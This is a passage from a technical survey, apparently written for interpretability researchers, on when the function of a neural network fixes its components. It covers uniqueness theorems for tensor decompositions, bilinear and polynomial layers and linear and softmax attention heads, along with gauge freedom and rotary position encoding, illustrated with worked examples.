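Suppose the data determine a plane in four dimensions but not the two factor vectors that span it, and we try to identify those factors as the sparsest vectors in the plane. This works if the true vectors are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), because every mixture of the two has four nonzero entries. It fails if they are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), because their difference, (0, 0, 1, 0), is sparser than either. Sparse factors are therefore not enough if their nonzero entries overlap too much.

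*When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to topic models, in which each word of a document comes from a hidden topic with its own word frequencies. Each column of the factor matrix holds one topic's word frequencies, and the tensor records how often words occur together. If a document has only one topic, the core is diagonal and the decomposition is CP. If every word has its own topic, the core is dense and the decomposition is a general Tucker decomposition. The paper studies the cases in between, where a topic persists for n words in a row and most entries of the core are zero in a known pattern.

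*When Are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* proves uniqueness when the topics use sufficiently different sets of words. If the tensor records 2n words at a time, the number of topics can grow as fast as pⁿ, where p is the vocabulary size. In the paper's random model, each topic must use at least on the order of log p words and at most on the order of p^(1/n), because topics with too few words cannot all be told apart and topics with too many overlap too much. The result also relies on persistence, meaning that several consecutive words share a topic. Without it, models with more topics than words are not identifiable in general. The usual generic theorems don't cover these sparse models, because they assume dense factors and ignore a measure-zero set that contains the sparse matrices.

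Sparsity is still an assumption, like perpendicularity in the SVD, but an analyst can partly test it against the data. Every R-dimensional subspace contains vectors with at least R − 1 zeros, because the R weights can be chosen to cancel that many entries. Finding up to R − 1 zeros in a factor is therefore not evidence of sparse structure. A full set of factors with many more zeros would be evidence, because a generic subspace contains no such vectors.

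## Uniqueness theorems for bilinear layers and polynomial networks

A bilinear layer's weights define a tensor T in CP form, so Kruskal's theorem applies to T. But the layer's function determines only part of T, so the theorem alone does not settle whether the layer's hidden units are unique.

### The symmetrised tensor

In the layer y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx), both input modes of T receive the same vector x. The entries T_oij and T_oji therefore multiply the same product xᵢxⱼ, and only their sum affects output o. Replacing both entries with their average gives the symmetrised tensor S:

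S_oij = ½(T_oij + T_oji).

The function determines S completely. If eᵢ is the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, we can read off each entry from three outputs:

S_oij = ½[y_o(eᵢ + eⱼ) − y_o(eᵢ) − y_o(eⱼ)].

Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors agree. (A layer with biases fits the same scheme if we append a constant 1 to x.)

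*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to define a measure called tensor similarity. The simplest version symmetrises the two networks' tensors, flattens each into a vector, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosine is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For example, the unit that computes x₁x₂ and its copy with L and R swapped have a cosine of 0 before symmetrisation and 1 after.

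Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a version that measures how well the outputs agree on random Gaussian inputs. For two bilinear layers A and B without biases, the expected dot product of the outputs is

2⟨S_A, S_B⟩ + Σ_o tr(S_A,o) tr(S_B,o),

where ⟨S_A, S_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and tr is the sum of a slice's diagonal. Dividing by the corresponding lengths gives a similarity score with the same guarantee. The score compares whole functions, and it can be 1 for two layers whose hidden units have nothing in common.

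### Products and squares

Hidden unit h multiplies l·x by r·x, where l and r are its rows of L and R, and adds the product to the output along its column d of D. In S, the unit appears as d ⊗ E, with

E = ½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ).

This matrix has rank two unless l and r are parallel. S is therefore a sum of block terms, and Kruskal's theorem does not apply to it directly. Splitting every E into two rank-one matrices does not make the theorem apply, because both resulting terms have the same output vector d, and two terms that share a vector can always be replaced by a different pair with the same sum.

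A layer with one hidden unit shows what survives. Polynomials factor uniquely, so the product (l·x)(r·x) determines its two linear factors up to order and scale. Usually the matrix in a block term does not determine its factors, but a matrix of the form ½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ) does. If we write the same product as a difference of squares, however, we have infinitely many choices. For every nonzero number t,

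(l·x)(r·x) = ¼[(t·l + r/t)·x]² − ¼[(t·l − r/t)·x]².

Here are two of the choices for the product x₁x₂:

```
t = 1:   x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)²   − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²
t = 2:   x₁x₂ = ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)²
```

Two hidden units with l = r can implement any of them, so one spare unit makes the description of a product ambiguous.

If a layer has several hidden units but only one output, the units mix even when none is spare. The output is then a single quadratic form xᵀQx, and many sums of products give the same Q. For example, for every t

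x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + t·x₃) + x₃(x₄ − t·x₁).

The terms t·x₁x₃ cancel. This formula shows only one of the ways the units can change without changing the output. A product of two linear forms in four variables has 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 free parameters, so two products have 14, while the quadratic form has only 10 coefficients. That leaves a family of equivalent units with four free parameters. In general, m units whose l and r vectors are all linearly independent belong to a family with 2m(m − 1) free parameters.

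### How several outputs separate the units

Suppose that the layer has a second output, which weights the two products differently:

```
y₁ = x₁x₂ +  x₃x₄
y₂ = x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄
```

Suppose also that a rival layer with two hidden units computes the same outputs. Since y₁ and y₂ are not multiples of each other, the rival's 2×2 matrix D must be invertible. Each of its products is then some combination

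αy₁ + βy₂ = (α + β)x₁x₂ + (α + 2β)x₃x₄.

If both coefficients on the right are nonzero, the matrix of this form has rank 4. A product of two linear forms has rank at most 2, so one coefficient must be zero. The rival's products are therefore multiples of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and its units match the original ones up to order and scale.

The argument fails if y₂ is 2x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄, because the second output then equals 2y₁ and adds no information. Likewise, when several units in a larger layer write to the same output direction, the function determines their combined quadratic form but not the separate products. For this reason, a commenter on the online post for *When Are Two Networks the Same?* prefers block terms to CP and Tucker decompositions, because components that write to the same direction belong in one group, however high the group's rank on the input side.

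For larger layers, simultaneous diagonalisation finds the matrix E of each unit and proves that it is unique, provided all the l and r vectors together are linearly independent and no two output vectors are parallel. Factoring E then gives l and r. With 768 inputs, the method can handle up to 384 units, since each unit uses two of the 768 dimensions.

### A layer with 3,072 hidden units

Transformers often have four times as many hidden units as residual stream dimensions. For a bilinear layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 hidden units, T is a 768×768×768 tensor with 3,072 terms. Kruskal's condition requires 3 × 768 ≥ 2m + 2, so it covers at most 1,151 hidden units, too few for this layer. Chiantini and Ottaviani's generic bound covers up to 36,960 terms, so T has a unique CP decomposition for almost all choices of weights.

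We learn little about the layer's function from this result, because adding an antisymmetric matrix to any slice of T leaves the output unchanged. Decomposing T recovers the stored weights, which were already available. The function depends on S, for which there are fewer theorems.

Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, prove that a decomposition of an I×J×K tensor into block terms of rank L is generically unique if the number of terms is at most (J − L)(K − L) and at most I. With L = 2 and every mode of size 768, the limit is 768 units. The theorem covers generic rank-two matrices, but symmetric ones have measure zero among them, so it doesn't establish uniqueness for S. A different argument does, with the same limit. With up to 768 units, generic output vectors are linearly independent, so a rival layer's products must again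 be combinations of the original products. Products of two linear forms form a 1,535-dimensional set in the 295,296-dimensional space of quadratic forms. By the generalised trisecant lemma, a standard result in algebraic geometry, the only products in the span of 768 generic products are multiples of those 768.

For 3,072 units we can at least count parameters. Each unit has 3 × 768 − 2 = 2,302 free parameters, so the units have about 7.1 million in total. S has 768 × 295,296 distinct entries, or about 227 million. The count rules out uniqueness only above 98,517 units, far more than 3,072.

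| Tensor | Result | Number of hidden units | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Kruskal | up to 1,151 | all weights that pass the test |
| T | Chiantini and Ottaviani | up to 36,960 | generic weights |
| T | Parameter count | above 196,778 | generic weights are not unique |
| S | Simultaneous diagonalisation | up to 384 | all weights that pass the test |
| S | Independent output vectors | up to 768 | generic weights |
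| S | Parameter count | above 98,517 | generic weights are not unique |

Having enough equations does not prove uniqueness. Two squares in three variables have six free numbers, and a quadratic form in three variables has six coefficients. Yet the squares are not unique, because

a² + b² = (a cos θ + b sin θ)² + (a sin θ − b cos θ)²

for every angle θ.

The rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the function's coefficients with respect to the weights, gives a better test. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fact about polynomial maps that also holds for bilinear layers. If the rank is as high as the rescaling freedom allows at even one setting of the weights, then for almost every setting, only finitely many others give the same function, apart from rescalings. If the rank is that high at the trained weights, no small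 change to them except rescaling leaves the function unchanged. For the layer above, the Jacobian would have more than seven million columns, so the test is practical only for much smaller layers.

Uniqueness theorems for generic weights may not apply to trained ones. Usevich and colleagues show that if a narrower network computes the same function, the wider network can represent it in infinitely many ways. The proof sets the spare unit's input weights to zero, so its output weights can take any values. The same construction works for a bilinear layer, so if training finds a function that needs only 3,071 of the 3,072 units, the weights are not unique.

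### Eigenvectors for a chosen output direction

Pearce and colleagues avoid the problem of mixing units by not looking for units at all. Their method collapses S along a chosen output direction u into a symmetric matrix Q, whose eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ give

u·y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

The formula reproduces the output along u exactly. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation of Q. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, they are unique up to sign when the eigenvalues are distinct.

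In the layer with two outputs, both outputs use the same units, but only y₂ has unique eigenvectors, up to scale. The matrix for y₂ = x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ has four distinct eigenvalues, 1, ½, −½ and −1, with eigenvectors corresponding to x₃ + x₄, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. For y₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, each occurring twice, so any rotation that mixes x₁ + x₂ with x₃ + x₄ gives equally valid eigenvectors.

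Requiring the directions to be perpendicular also selects one difference of squares from each product's infinite family. If l and r have length one, the eigenvectors of ½(lrᵀ + rlᵀ) point along l + r and l − r, which corresponds to t = 1. The hidden unit takes dot products of the input with l and r, but neither of these is an eigenvector unless l and r are parallel.

The selection depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we record z₁ = 2x₁ instead of x₁. The product x₁x₂ becomes ½z₁x₂, with eigenvectors along z₁ + x₂ and z₁ − x₂. In the old coordinates these are 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂, so the method now picks different directions for the same function. Rotating the residual stream does not cause this change, but stretching it along one axis can. The method therefore assumes that lengths and angles in the input space are meaningful, which we cannot justify from the function alone.

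A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs has an alternative description that does not depend on the coordinates. In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found an interaction matrix with two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. If a and b are the input's components along the two eigenvectors, these contribute

0.62a² − 0.66b² ≈ (0.79a + 0.81b)(0.79a − 0.81b).

The left side is unique only if its vectors are required to be perpendicular, while the right side is unique up to order and scale without that requirement. The product may also be easier to interpret. Pearce and colleagues report that a sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so its contributions cancel. In the product form, such a feature activates one factor and leaves the other near zero. But the choice to keep only two eigenvectors depends on lengths and angles.

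The analyst also has to supply the output direction. A digit classifier has one natural direction per digit. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues take the directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express activations through a few features at a time. Their results for these models therefore depend on a dataset as well as on the weights. Eigenvectors for different output directions need not be perpendicular, and an input along one of them can affect several outputs.

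If no directions are available, Pearce and colleagues suggest flattening S into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, then computing its SVD. For the layer with outputs y₁ and y₂, the SVD returns these two quadratic forms, up to scale:

```
0.53 x₁x₂ + 0.85 x₃x₄
0.85 x₁x₂ − 0.53 x₃x₄
```

Both mix the two hidden units. The SVD requires perpendicular output vectors, but the units write along (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are not perpendicular. A block term decomposition of the same tensor recovers x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ exactly, without constraining the angles between output vectors. Pearce and colleagues expect orthogonality to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues matter, and they suggest sparse dictionary methods to relax it.

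### Powers instead of products

Usevich and colleagues study networks whose hidden units raise a single linear function of their input to a fixed power r, called the activation degree. For r = 2, a unit with input weights v and output weights w contributes w(v·x)². Its term in the symmetrised tensor is w ⊗ v ⊗ v, which has rank one, so Kruskal's theorem applies. For a general degree, the tensor has r + 1 modes, and v appears in r of them. The version of the theorem for several modes then guarantees a unique decomposition if

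k_W + r·k_V ≥ 2m + r,

where m is the number of hidden units and the columns of V and W are the units' input and output weights. Generic matrices have the largest k-ranks that their sizes permit. For n inputs and p outputs, the condition becomes

r ≥ (2m − min(p, m)) / (min(n, m) − 1).

A network with three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs needs degree r ≥ (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2, so squares are enough. With one output, the bound rises to 3, and squares do fail because the rotation by θ mixes them, while cubes give a unique decomposition. For 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 hidden units, the condition requires degree 8. Usevich and colleagues note that stronger generic theorems would lower such bounds, but that their theorem comes with standard polynomial-time algorithms for recovering the weights.

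Rewriting each product as two squares does not extend any of these results to bilinear layers, because the two squares would share an output vector. This would make k_W equal to 1, and for r = 2 the condition would fail at every size.

The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem of 1995 shows how special degree 2 is for networks with one output. Massarenti and Mella (2025) restate it for networks in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*. The theorem compares the dimension of the set of functions a network can compute with the dimension predicted by counting parameters. For degree 2, the true dimension is smaller than predicted whenever the number of hidden units is at least two and less than the number of inputs. For all higher degrees combined, this happens in only four cases, such as five hidden units of degree 4 with three inputs.

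### Deep polynomial networks

For deeper networks, Usevich and colleagues reduce the problem to pairs of consecutive layers. One treats each pair as a two-layer network but sets its input width to the smallest width that has occurred so far. If every pair passes, the deep network is finitely identifiable: for almost all weights, only finitely many other settings compute the same function, apart from reordering and rescaling the hidden units. The main consequences are:

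- If the widths never increase, degree 2 is enough in every layer, except that a network with a single output needs degree 3 in its last hidden layer.
- If the network widens again after a bottleneck of width b, it is enough that each later hidden layer has a width of at most r(b − 1).
- For arbitrary widths of at least two, it is enough that each hidden layer's degree is at least twice its width minus one.

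A similar result holds for networks with biases, with slightly higher degrees.

The test must use the smallest width so far as the input width for each pair of layers. Consider a network with widths 2, 3, 3 and 1 that uses cubes in both hidden layers. If each pair is tested with its actual input width, both pass, since widths 2, 3 and 3 require degree 3 and widths 3, 3 and 1 require degree 2.5. But the network has 18 weights, and rescaling its six hidden units accounts for six of them, leaving 12 free parameters. Its output is a polynomial of degree 9 in two variables, which has only 10 coefficients, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function even after accounting for rescaling. With the smallest width so far as the input width, the second pair has widths 2, 3 and 1 and requires degree 5, so the network correctly fails the test.

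Usevich and colleagues originally claimed that a deep network is unique exactly when every pair of consecutive layers is. They withdrew the claim because of a mistake in the proof, and the final version of the paper includes counterexamples. One of them consists of two networks that use only squares:

```
Network A squares x₁ and x₂:
  h₁ = x₁² + x₂²                        y₁ = h₁²
  h₂ = x₁² − x₂²                        y₂ = h₂²

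Network B squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂:
  g₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²        y₁ = g₁²
  g₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²        y₂ = g₁² − g₂²
```

Since g₁ = x₁² + x₂² and g₂ = 2x₁x₂, both networks output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². All their weight matrices are invertible, and each pair of consecutive layers is unique on its own. Yet the first layer appears to handle the two inputs separately in network A and to work with their sum and difference in network B. Such weights are exceptional, but training might well find them because they are simple.

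The example also shows a limit of tensor similarity for deep networks. The tensor of a whole stack of layers is usually too large to build, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. Their recursive algorithm gives networks A and B a similarity of about 0.41, although the two compute the same function. A score below 1 therefore does not prove that two stacks compute different functions, though a score of 1 still guarantees that they compute the same function up to a positive factor.

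Finite identifiability does not determine whether generic weights have exactly one representation or several. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there is only one. Massarenti and Mella prove this for networks with at least two outputs if each hidden layer's degree is at least one less than twice its width. A hidden layer of width 768 would need degree at least 1,535, while a bilinear layer has degree 2. They also show that any degree bound that works for all architectures must grow in proportion to the width. Narrowing networks with squared activations are finitely identifiable, but the conjecture remains open for them.

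Activation functions that are sums of several powers are even harder to analyze. According to *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the question for generic polynomials of large degree leads to an unsolved problem in commutative algebra.

Most language models use activation functions that are not polynomials. Borsoi and colleagues describe an approach for such functions that uses derivatives. The derivative matrix of the two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x) at an input x is W₂ diag(σ′(W₁x)) W₁. Only the diagonal changes with the input, so stacking the matrices for different inputs gives a tensor in CP form, and the uniqueness of that form carries over to the weights. In a gated layer, the product rule gives each hidden unit two terms with the same output vector, so block terms of rank two appear again. With three layers, the derivatives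 no longer form a sum of separate terms, so the CP theorems do not apply.

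## Uniqueness theorems for attention

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so researchers who want to explain the layer head by head need the sum to determine the heads. In linear attention, whether it does depends on the ranks of the heads' matrices, while in softmax attention the sum determines the heads almost regardless of rank.

### Mixing heads in linear attention

Write A_h for the QK matrix of head h and B_h for its OV matrix. The output of a linear attention layer at token i is

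Σ_h Σ_j (xᵢᵀ A_h xⱼ) B_h xⱼ.

The heads enter this formula only through the four-mode tensor A₁⊗B₁ + A₂⊗B₂ + …, with one term per head. If we flatten each A_h and each B_h into a long vector, the sum becomes a product of two ordinary matrices with one column per head, and it has the same freedom as the table of test scores. With two heads, any invertible 2×2 matrix can mix the QK matrices if its inverse transpose mixes the OV matrices. For example, for every number t

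A₁⊗B₁ + A₂⊗B₂ = (A₁ + t·A₂)⊗B₁ + A₂⊗(B₂ − t·B₁).

Suppose that tokens have two coordinates, and that head 1 compares the first coordinates of two tokens while head 2 compares the second coordinates. For t = 1, the QK matrices change as follows:

```
original:   head 1: | 1  0 |    head 2: | 0  0 |
                    | 0  0 |            | 0  1 |

mixed:      head 1: | 1  0 |    head 2: | 0  0 |
                    | 0  1 |            | 0  1 |
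```

In the mixed version, head 1 scores each token by its full dot product with the current token, so a researcher might call it a similarity head. The original layer has no such head, yet the two layers compute the same function.

The mixed QK matrix has rank 2, while both originals have rank 1. A head whose query and key vectors have length r can't have a QK matrix of rank above r, so a head with r = 1 can't implement this mixture. Likewise, the sum of two typical rank-64 QK matrices in a 768-dimensional residual stream has rank 128, which is too high for a head with 64-dimensional query and key vectors.

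The key side of A_h and the input side of B_h both receive xⱼ, so the function determines only the tensor symmetrised over those two modes. The rank limit is still enough to make the heads of a typical linear layer unique up to order and scale.

Suppose that the heads' query spaces are linearly independent of each other, as are their key spaces and their output spaces, and that every B_h has rank at least two. Let a rival layer with the same number of heads and the same rank limit compute the same function. Choose a query token x to which only one rival head responds, and vary another token y. The part of the rival's output that is quadratic in y is (k′·y)B′y for some key vector k′, so it vanishes whenever y is perpendicular to k′. The original heads write to independent spaces and can't cancel each other, so the quadratic part of every original head that responds to x must vanish for the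 same y. The key vector of each such head is therefore parallel to k′. Only one head can satisfy this, because the key spaces are independent. Its key vector and OV matrix then match those of the rival head up to scale, and repeating the argument for other choices of x matches all the heads.

Generic weights meet these assumptions if the number of heads times the head dimension is at most the width of the stream. For example, twelve heads of dimension 64 reach this limit exactly in a stream of width 768.

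Grouped-query attention, which many current language models use, violates the assumption about key spaces. The heads in a group share their key and value weights, so A₁ + t·A₂ equals (W_Q1 + t·W_Q2)ᵀW_K and its rank stays at 64 or below. The compensating change to the OV matrices also keeps their ranks at 64 or below, because the heads share value weights. If the attention were linear, we could therefore replace the A matrices in a group with any invertible linear combinations of them and adjust the OV matrices to keep the layer's output the same.

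### One linear head, and stacks of them

A single head has no other head to mix with. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that the function of one linear head determines A and B up to a scale factor that can move between them. The inputs need at least two tokens, and the function must not be zero everywhere. There is one exception, which occurs when both matrices have rank one. If A = qkᵀ and B = ovᵀ, the output at token i is

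Σ_j (q·xᵢ)(k·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) o,

and exchanging k and v changes nothing. Suppose that k measures whether a token is a verb and v measures whether it is in the past tense. A head that attends to verbs and reads off their tense then computes the same function as a head that attends to past-tense tokens and reads off whether they are verbs.

The proof uses the unique factorization of polynomials. If A has rank at least two, xᵢᵀAxⱼ does not factor, so it must also appear in any other description. If A has rank one and B has a higher rank, k·xⱼ is the only linear form in xⱼ that all the output coordinates share. The key and value vectors can be swapped only when both ranks are one.

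Rank-one heads have measure zero among heads with two or more dimensions. However, Henry and colleagues show that rank-one heads are singular points of the set of functions that a head can compute, and training may tend towards such points. If it does, the exception could matter more in practice than its measure suggests.

For a stack of single-head linear attention layers, Henry and colleagues work with the effective parameters that Konda later used for softmax attention. These are the score matrices, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all value matrices. They prove that the function determines these parameters up to rescaling if the inputs have at least three tokens, the value product is not zero, every effective score matrix has rank at least two, and no effective score matrix after the first layer is skew-symmetric (equal to minus its own transpose).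 The scale factors compound because each layer is cubic in its input. In a three-layer stack, multiplying the first effective score matrix by λ multiplies the output by λ⁹, and rescaling the value product can cancel this factor.

A model with l layers whose query, key and value matrices are all d×d has 3ld² weights, but the functions it can represent form a set of dimension only (l + 1)d² − l. With 12 layers, that is 36d² weights for roughly 13d² dimensions.

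### How softmax separates heads

Softmax removes the freedom to rescale A and B, because doubling all the scores does not double the attention weights. Henry and colleagues prove that a single softmax head determines A and B exactly, unless its output is always zero.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, show how to read off the parameters of such a head from chosen inputs. In their model, a value vector v replaces B, so that the output at the last token is a single number. With only one token x in the input, its attention weight is 1 and the output is v·x, so d inputs reveal v. Next, take the two tokens y + u and y, with y last. The output is

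v·y + σ(yᵀAu)(v·u),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If v·u is not zero, we can solve for σ(yᵀAu), invert σ, and obtain one linear equation for the entries of A. A further d² inputs give all of A. For d = 768, the whole procedure takes about 590,000 inputs, which may contain any vectors and need not correspond to words.

With several heads, only the sum of their outputs is visible. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by repeating a token. The input consists of one perturbed token y + u followed by m copies of y. In head h, the perturbed token receives the weight r_h/(m + r_h), where r_h = exp(yᵀA_h u). Subtracting the output for y alone leaves

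R(m) = Σ_h r_h(v_h·u)/(m + r_h).

Here is an example with two heads, where r₁ = 1, r₂ = 3 and both v_h·u equal 1:

```
m       1      2       3      4
R(m)    5/4    14/15   3/4    22/35
```

An observer who knows only that there are two heads can write R(m) as a linear polynomial over a quadratic one. The four measurements fix its coefficients:

R(m) = (4m + 6)/(m² + 4m + 3).

The denominator is zero at m = −1 and m = −3, so r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 3. The logarithms of r₁ and r₂ are the two heads' score differences, 0 and about 1.1.

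Terms with different values of r_h can't cancel, because as m approaches −r_h, the term for head h grows without bound while the others stay finite. In linear attention, the same experiment would produce a straight line in m. Its slope and intercept would be sums over all the heads, so the experiment could not separate the heads' contributions.

Each pair of vectors u and y yields an unordered list of score differences, one per head. To match entries across lists, Kim and Kim use the fact that the score difference yᵀA_h u is linear in u. If three entries belong to the same head, the one for u₁ + u₂ must equal the sum of those for u₁ and u₂, and for randomly chosen vectors no other combination fits. The algorithm uses 4Hd² − 2H + 1 inputs for H heads, which is 524,273 inputs for d = 128 and eight heads. It recovered every head in all 100 test models from outputs accurate to 180 digits, but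 it often fails when the outputs are rounded to ordinary precision.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, had already proved the corresponding theorem for a layer's full output. If the outputs of heads with pairwise distinct QK matrices add up to zero on every input of every length, all their OV matrices are zero. To compare two layers, we can combine their heads into one layer and negate the second layer's OV matrices. If both layers compute the same function, the combined layer outputs zero. A QK matrix that occurs in only one layer must then have a zero OV matrix. So if neither layer has zero OV matrices or repeated QK matrices, they have the same heads, possibly in a different order.

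Unlike Kruskal's theorem, this result puts no limit on the number of terms. The heads may read from overlapping spaces, and their QK matrices may have full rank. Uniqueness can fail only when QK matrices coincide exactly. The result does not show that each head is a mechanism, since a computation can span several heads.

If two heads share a QK matrix, they attend to the same tokens on every input, so the layer's function determines only the sum of their OV matrices. Kim and Kim therefore define a canonical form that merges heads with the same QK matrix by adding their value vectors, and removes any merged head whose sum is zero. Two layers compute the same function exactly when their canonical forms agree. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that multi-head attention is not identifiable without further assumptions, such as that the heads occupy orthogonal subspaces. The two results are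 compatible because Kim and Kim seek to identify only the merged heads, while Bhattamishra and colleagues seek the parameters of every original head.

Inputs of three tokens are enough to distinguish any two canonical forms, but inputs of two tokens are not. Consider two heads with QK matrices A and −A and the same value vector. With two tokens, if the first head gives the other token a weight of σ(s), the second gives it 1 − σ(s). These two weights sum to 1, so the heads' combined output is the same for every A. With three tokens, the two heads' weights on a token no longer sum to a constant, so A affects the output.

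Uniqueness still holds for a single layer with a causal mask and a skip connection. The last token can attend to all the others even under a causal mask, and Kim and Kim use only the output at that token. A skip connection adds the input to the output, so we can subtract the input.

### What stays free inside a head

These theorems determine a head's QK matrix but not the query and key weights behind it. Henry and colleagues prove that when the QK matrix has the full rank r that the head allows, any two factorisations are related by exactly one invertible r×r matrix, so the head's gauge freedom is the only freedom in the weights. The same is true of the value and output weights. Tran and colleagues combine these facts to show that if all the QK and OV matrices have full head rank and the QK matrices are distinct, a softmax layer's function determines its heads up to their order and two invertible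 matrices per head.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that this freedom accounts for 1/(2H) of the layer's weights when H heads divide the stream evenly. That is half of the weights with one head and about 4% with 12 heads.

However, even 4% is enough to leave claims about single directions unsupported. The query weights of a head with 64 dimensions have 64 rows, each a direction in the residual stream. The function determines the space these rows span, but for any nonzero vector in that space, some choice of gauge makes it the first row. If a researcher finds that row 17 responds to names, an equivalent model exists in which no row does. Claims about a single key direction or a single row of the value weights have the same problem.

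Claims about the whole QK matrix avoid the problem. When the current token is x, the head scores each of the other tokens by its dot product with the vector Aᵀx, which is the same in every gauge. A researcher can therefore ask which tokens the head scores highest when the current token is a particular name. The SVD of the QK matrix is also the same in every gauge, but its individual directions depend on the requirement that they be perpendicular.

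Biases add another freedom. If the queries are W_Q xᵢ + b_Q and the keys are W_K xⱼ + b_K, the key bias adds the same amount to the scores of all the tokens that token i can attend to. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, so the key bias has no effect. Morrow treats key biases as a curiosity, since they make up a tiny share of the parameters.

### Rotary position encoding

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which greatly reduces the query-key freedom. It groups the 64 dimensions of the query and key vectors into 32 planes and rotates the vectors in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every plane turns at its own speed. The score of two tokens whose positions differ by n is then

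xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R_n W_K xⱼ,

where R_n contains the 32 rotations. A gauge matrix on the query side now has to pass through R_n before it can cancel against its inverse on the key side, and it has to do so for every n.

Most matrices can't. In one plane, let the query and key vectors both be (1, 0), and let two tokens be far enough apart for a quarter turn:

```
                query     key        score at n = 0   after a quarter turn
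original        (1, 0)    (1, 0)           1                  0
new gauge       (1, 0)    (1, −1)          1                  1
```

The second row comes from multiplying the query by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the key by that matrix's inverse transpose. This leaves the score unchanged when there is no rotation but changes it after a quarter turn.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that rotary encoding reduces the query-key freedom to a scaled rotation in each plane. The query and key vectors can rotate together by any angle, and the query can grow by a factor if the key shrinks by the same factor. That leaves two free numbers per plane, or 64 per head, compared with 4,096 without rotary encoding. The value-output freedom stays at 4,096. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector to each token before the layer, which changes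 neither freedom.

Because the planes turn at different speeds, the function also determines each plane's contribution to the QK matrix. A head's QK matrix therefore splits into 32 pieces of rank at most two, and unlike the rank-one pieces of an ordinary QK matrix, these pieces are unique. A claim that the slowest plane of a head compares the topics of two tokens refers to something the function determines. But a single query direction within the plane is still arbitrary, since it can turn together with its key. (Rotary encoding also gives the key bias an effect, because its contribution to the score now varies with the distance between the tokens.)

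*GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a compression method that chooses convenient rotations of a model's weights. It uses the value-output rotations but skips the query-key rotations, because rotary encoding leaves too few of them to be useful. In grouped-query attention, heads that share value weights must also share a rotation.

Tran and colleagues also measured how much the gauge matters in trained networks. They took six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, reset the first attention layer, and retrained only that layer from different random seeds. They then interpolated between the weights of two retrained versions. Without alignment, the loss rose along the path. Matching the order of the heads left 62–91% of this rise, and aligning the gauge inside each head as well left only 7–12%. Most of the rise therefore came from the arbitrary choice of gauge.

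This shows only that the weights between the retrained layers worked almost as well, not that the layers had the same QK matrices. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models on large datasets such as WikiText-103, alignment did not remove the rise.

To match the heads, they compare QK and OV matrices after subtracting the mean from each row of every QK matrix. The subtraction makes sense if a normalisation step has made each token's coordinates sum to zero, because adding a constant to every entry in a row of the QK matrix then has no effect on the scores. The uniqueness theorems assume that tokens can be arbitrary vectors. When the layer's real inputs are more limited, the theorems determine only the part of a QK matrix that affects the scores on those inputs.

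### Deep softmax attention

For a stack of single-head softmax layers, Henry and colleagues conjectured that the function determines the effective parameters for almost all weights. They tested two-layer networks numerically with widths from 3 to 10, and the dimension of the set of functions matched the prediction every time. In October 2026 Konda proved the conjecture for all analytic attention functions (those described by a power series around each point), including softmax. For softmax, the theorem requires only that the combined value matrix L is not zero and that none of the effective score matrices M_i, except possibly the last, is skew-symmetric.

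The proof recovers the layers one at a time. If all the tokens are equal to m, every layer leaves them unchanged apart from its value matrix, so the output is Lm. This reveals L. Now take two tokens that differ slightly, m + εz and m − εz. After the first layer, leaving out value matrices, their mean and half their difference are

mean: m + ε²(mᵀM₁z)z + smaller terms

half the difference: ε³(zᵀM₁z)z + smaller terms.

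The second layer thus receives tokens that are much closer together, and its own effect on the mean is correspondingly smaller:

| Layer | Spread of the tokens on entry | Leading effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε² |
| 2 | ε³ | ε⁶ |
| 3 | ε⁹ | ε¹⁸ |

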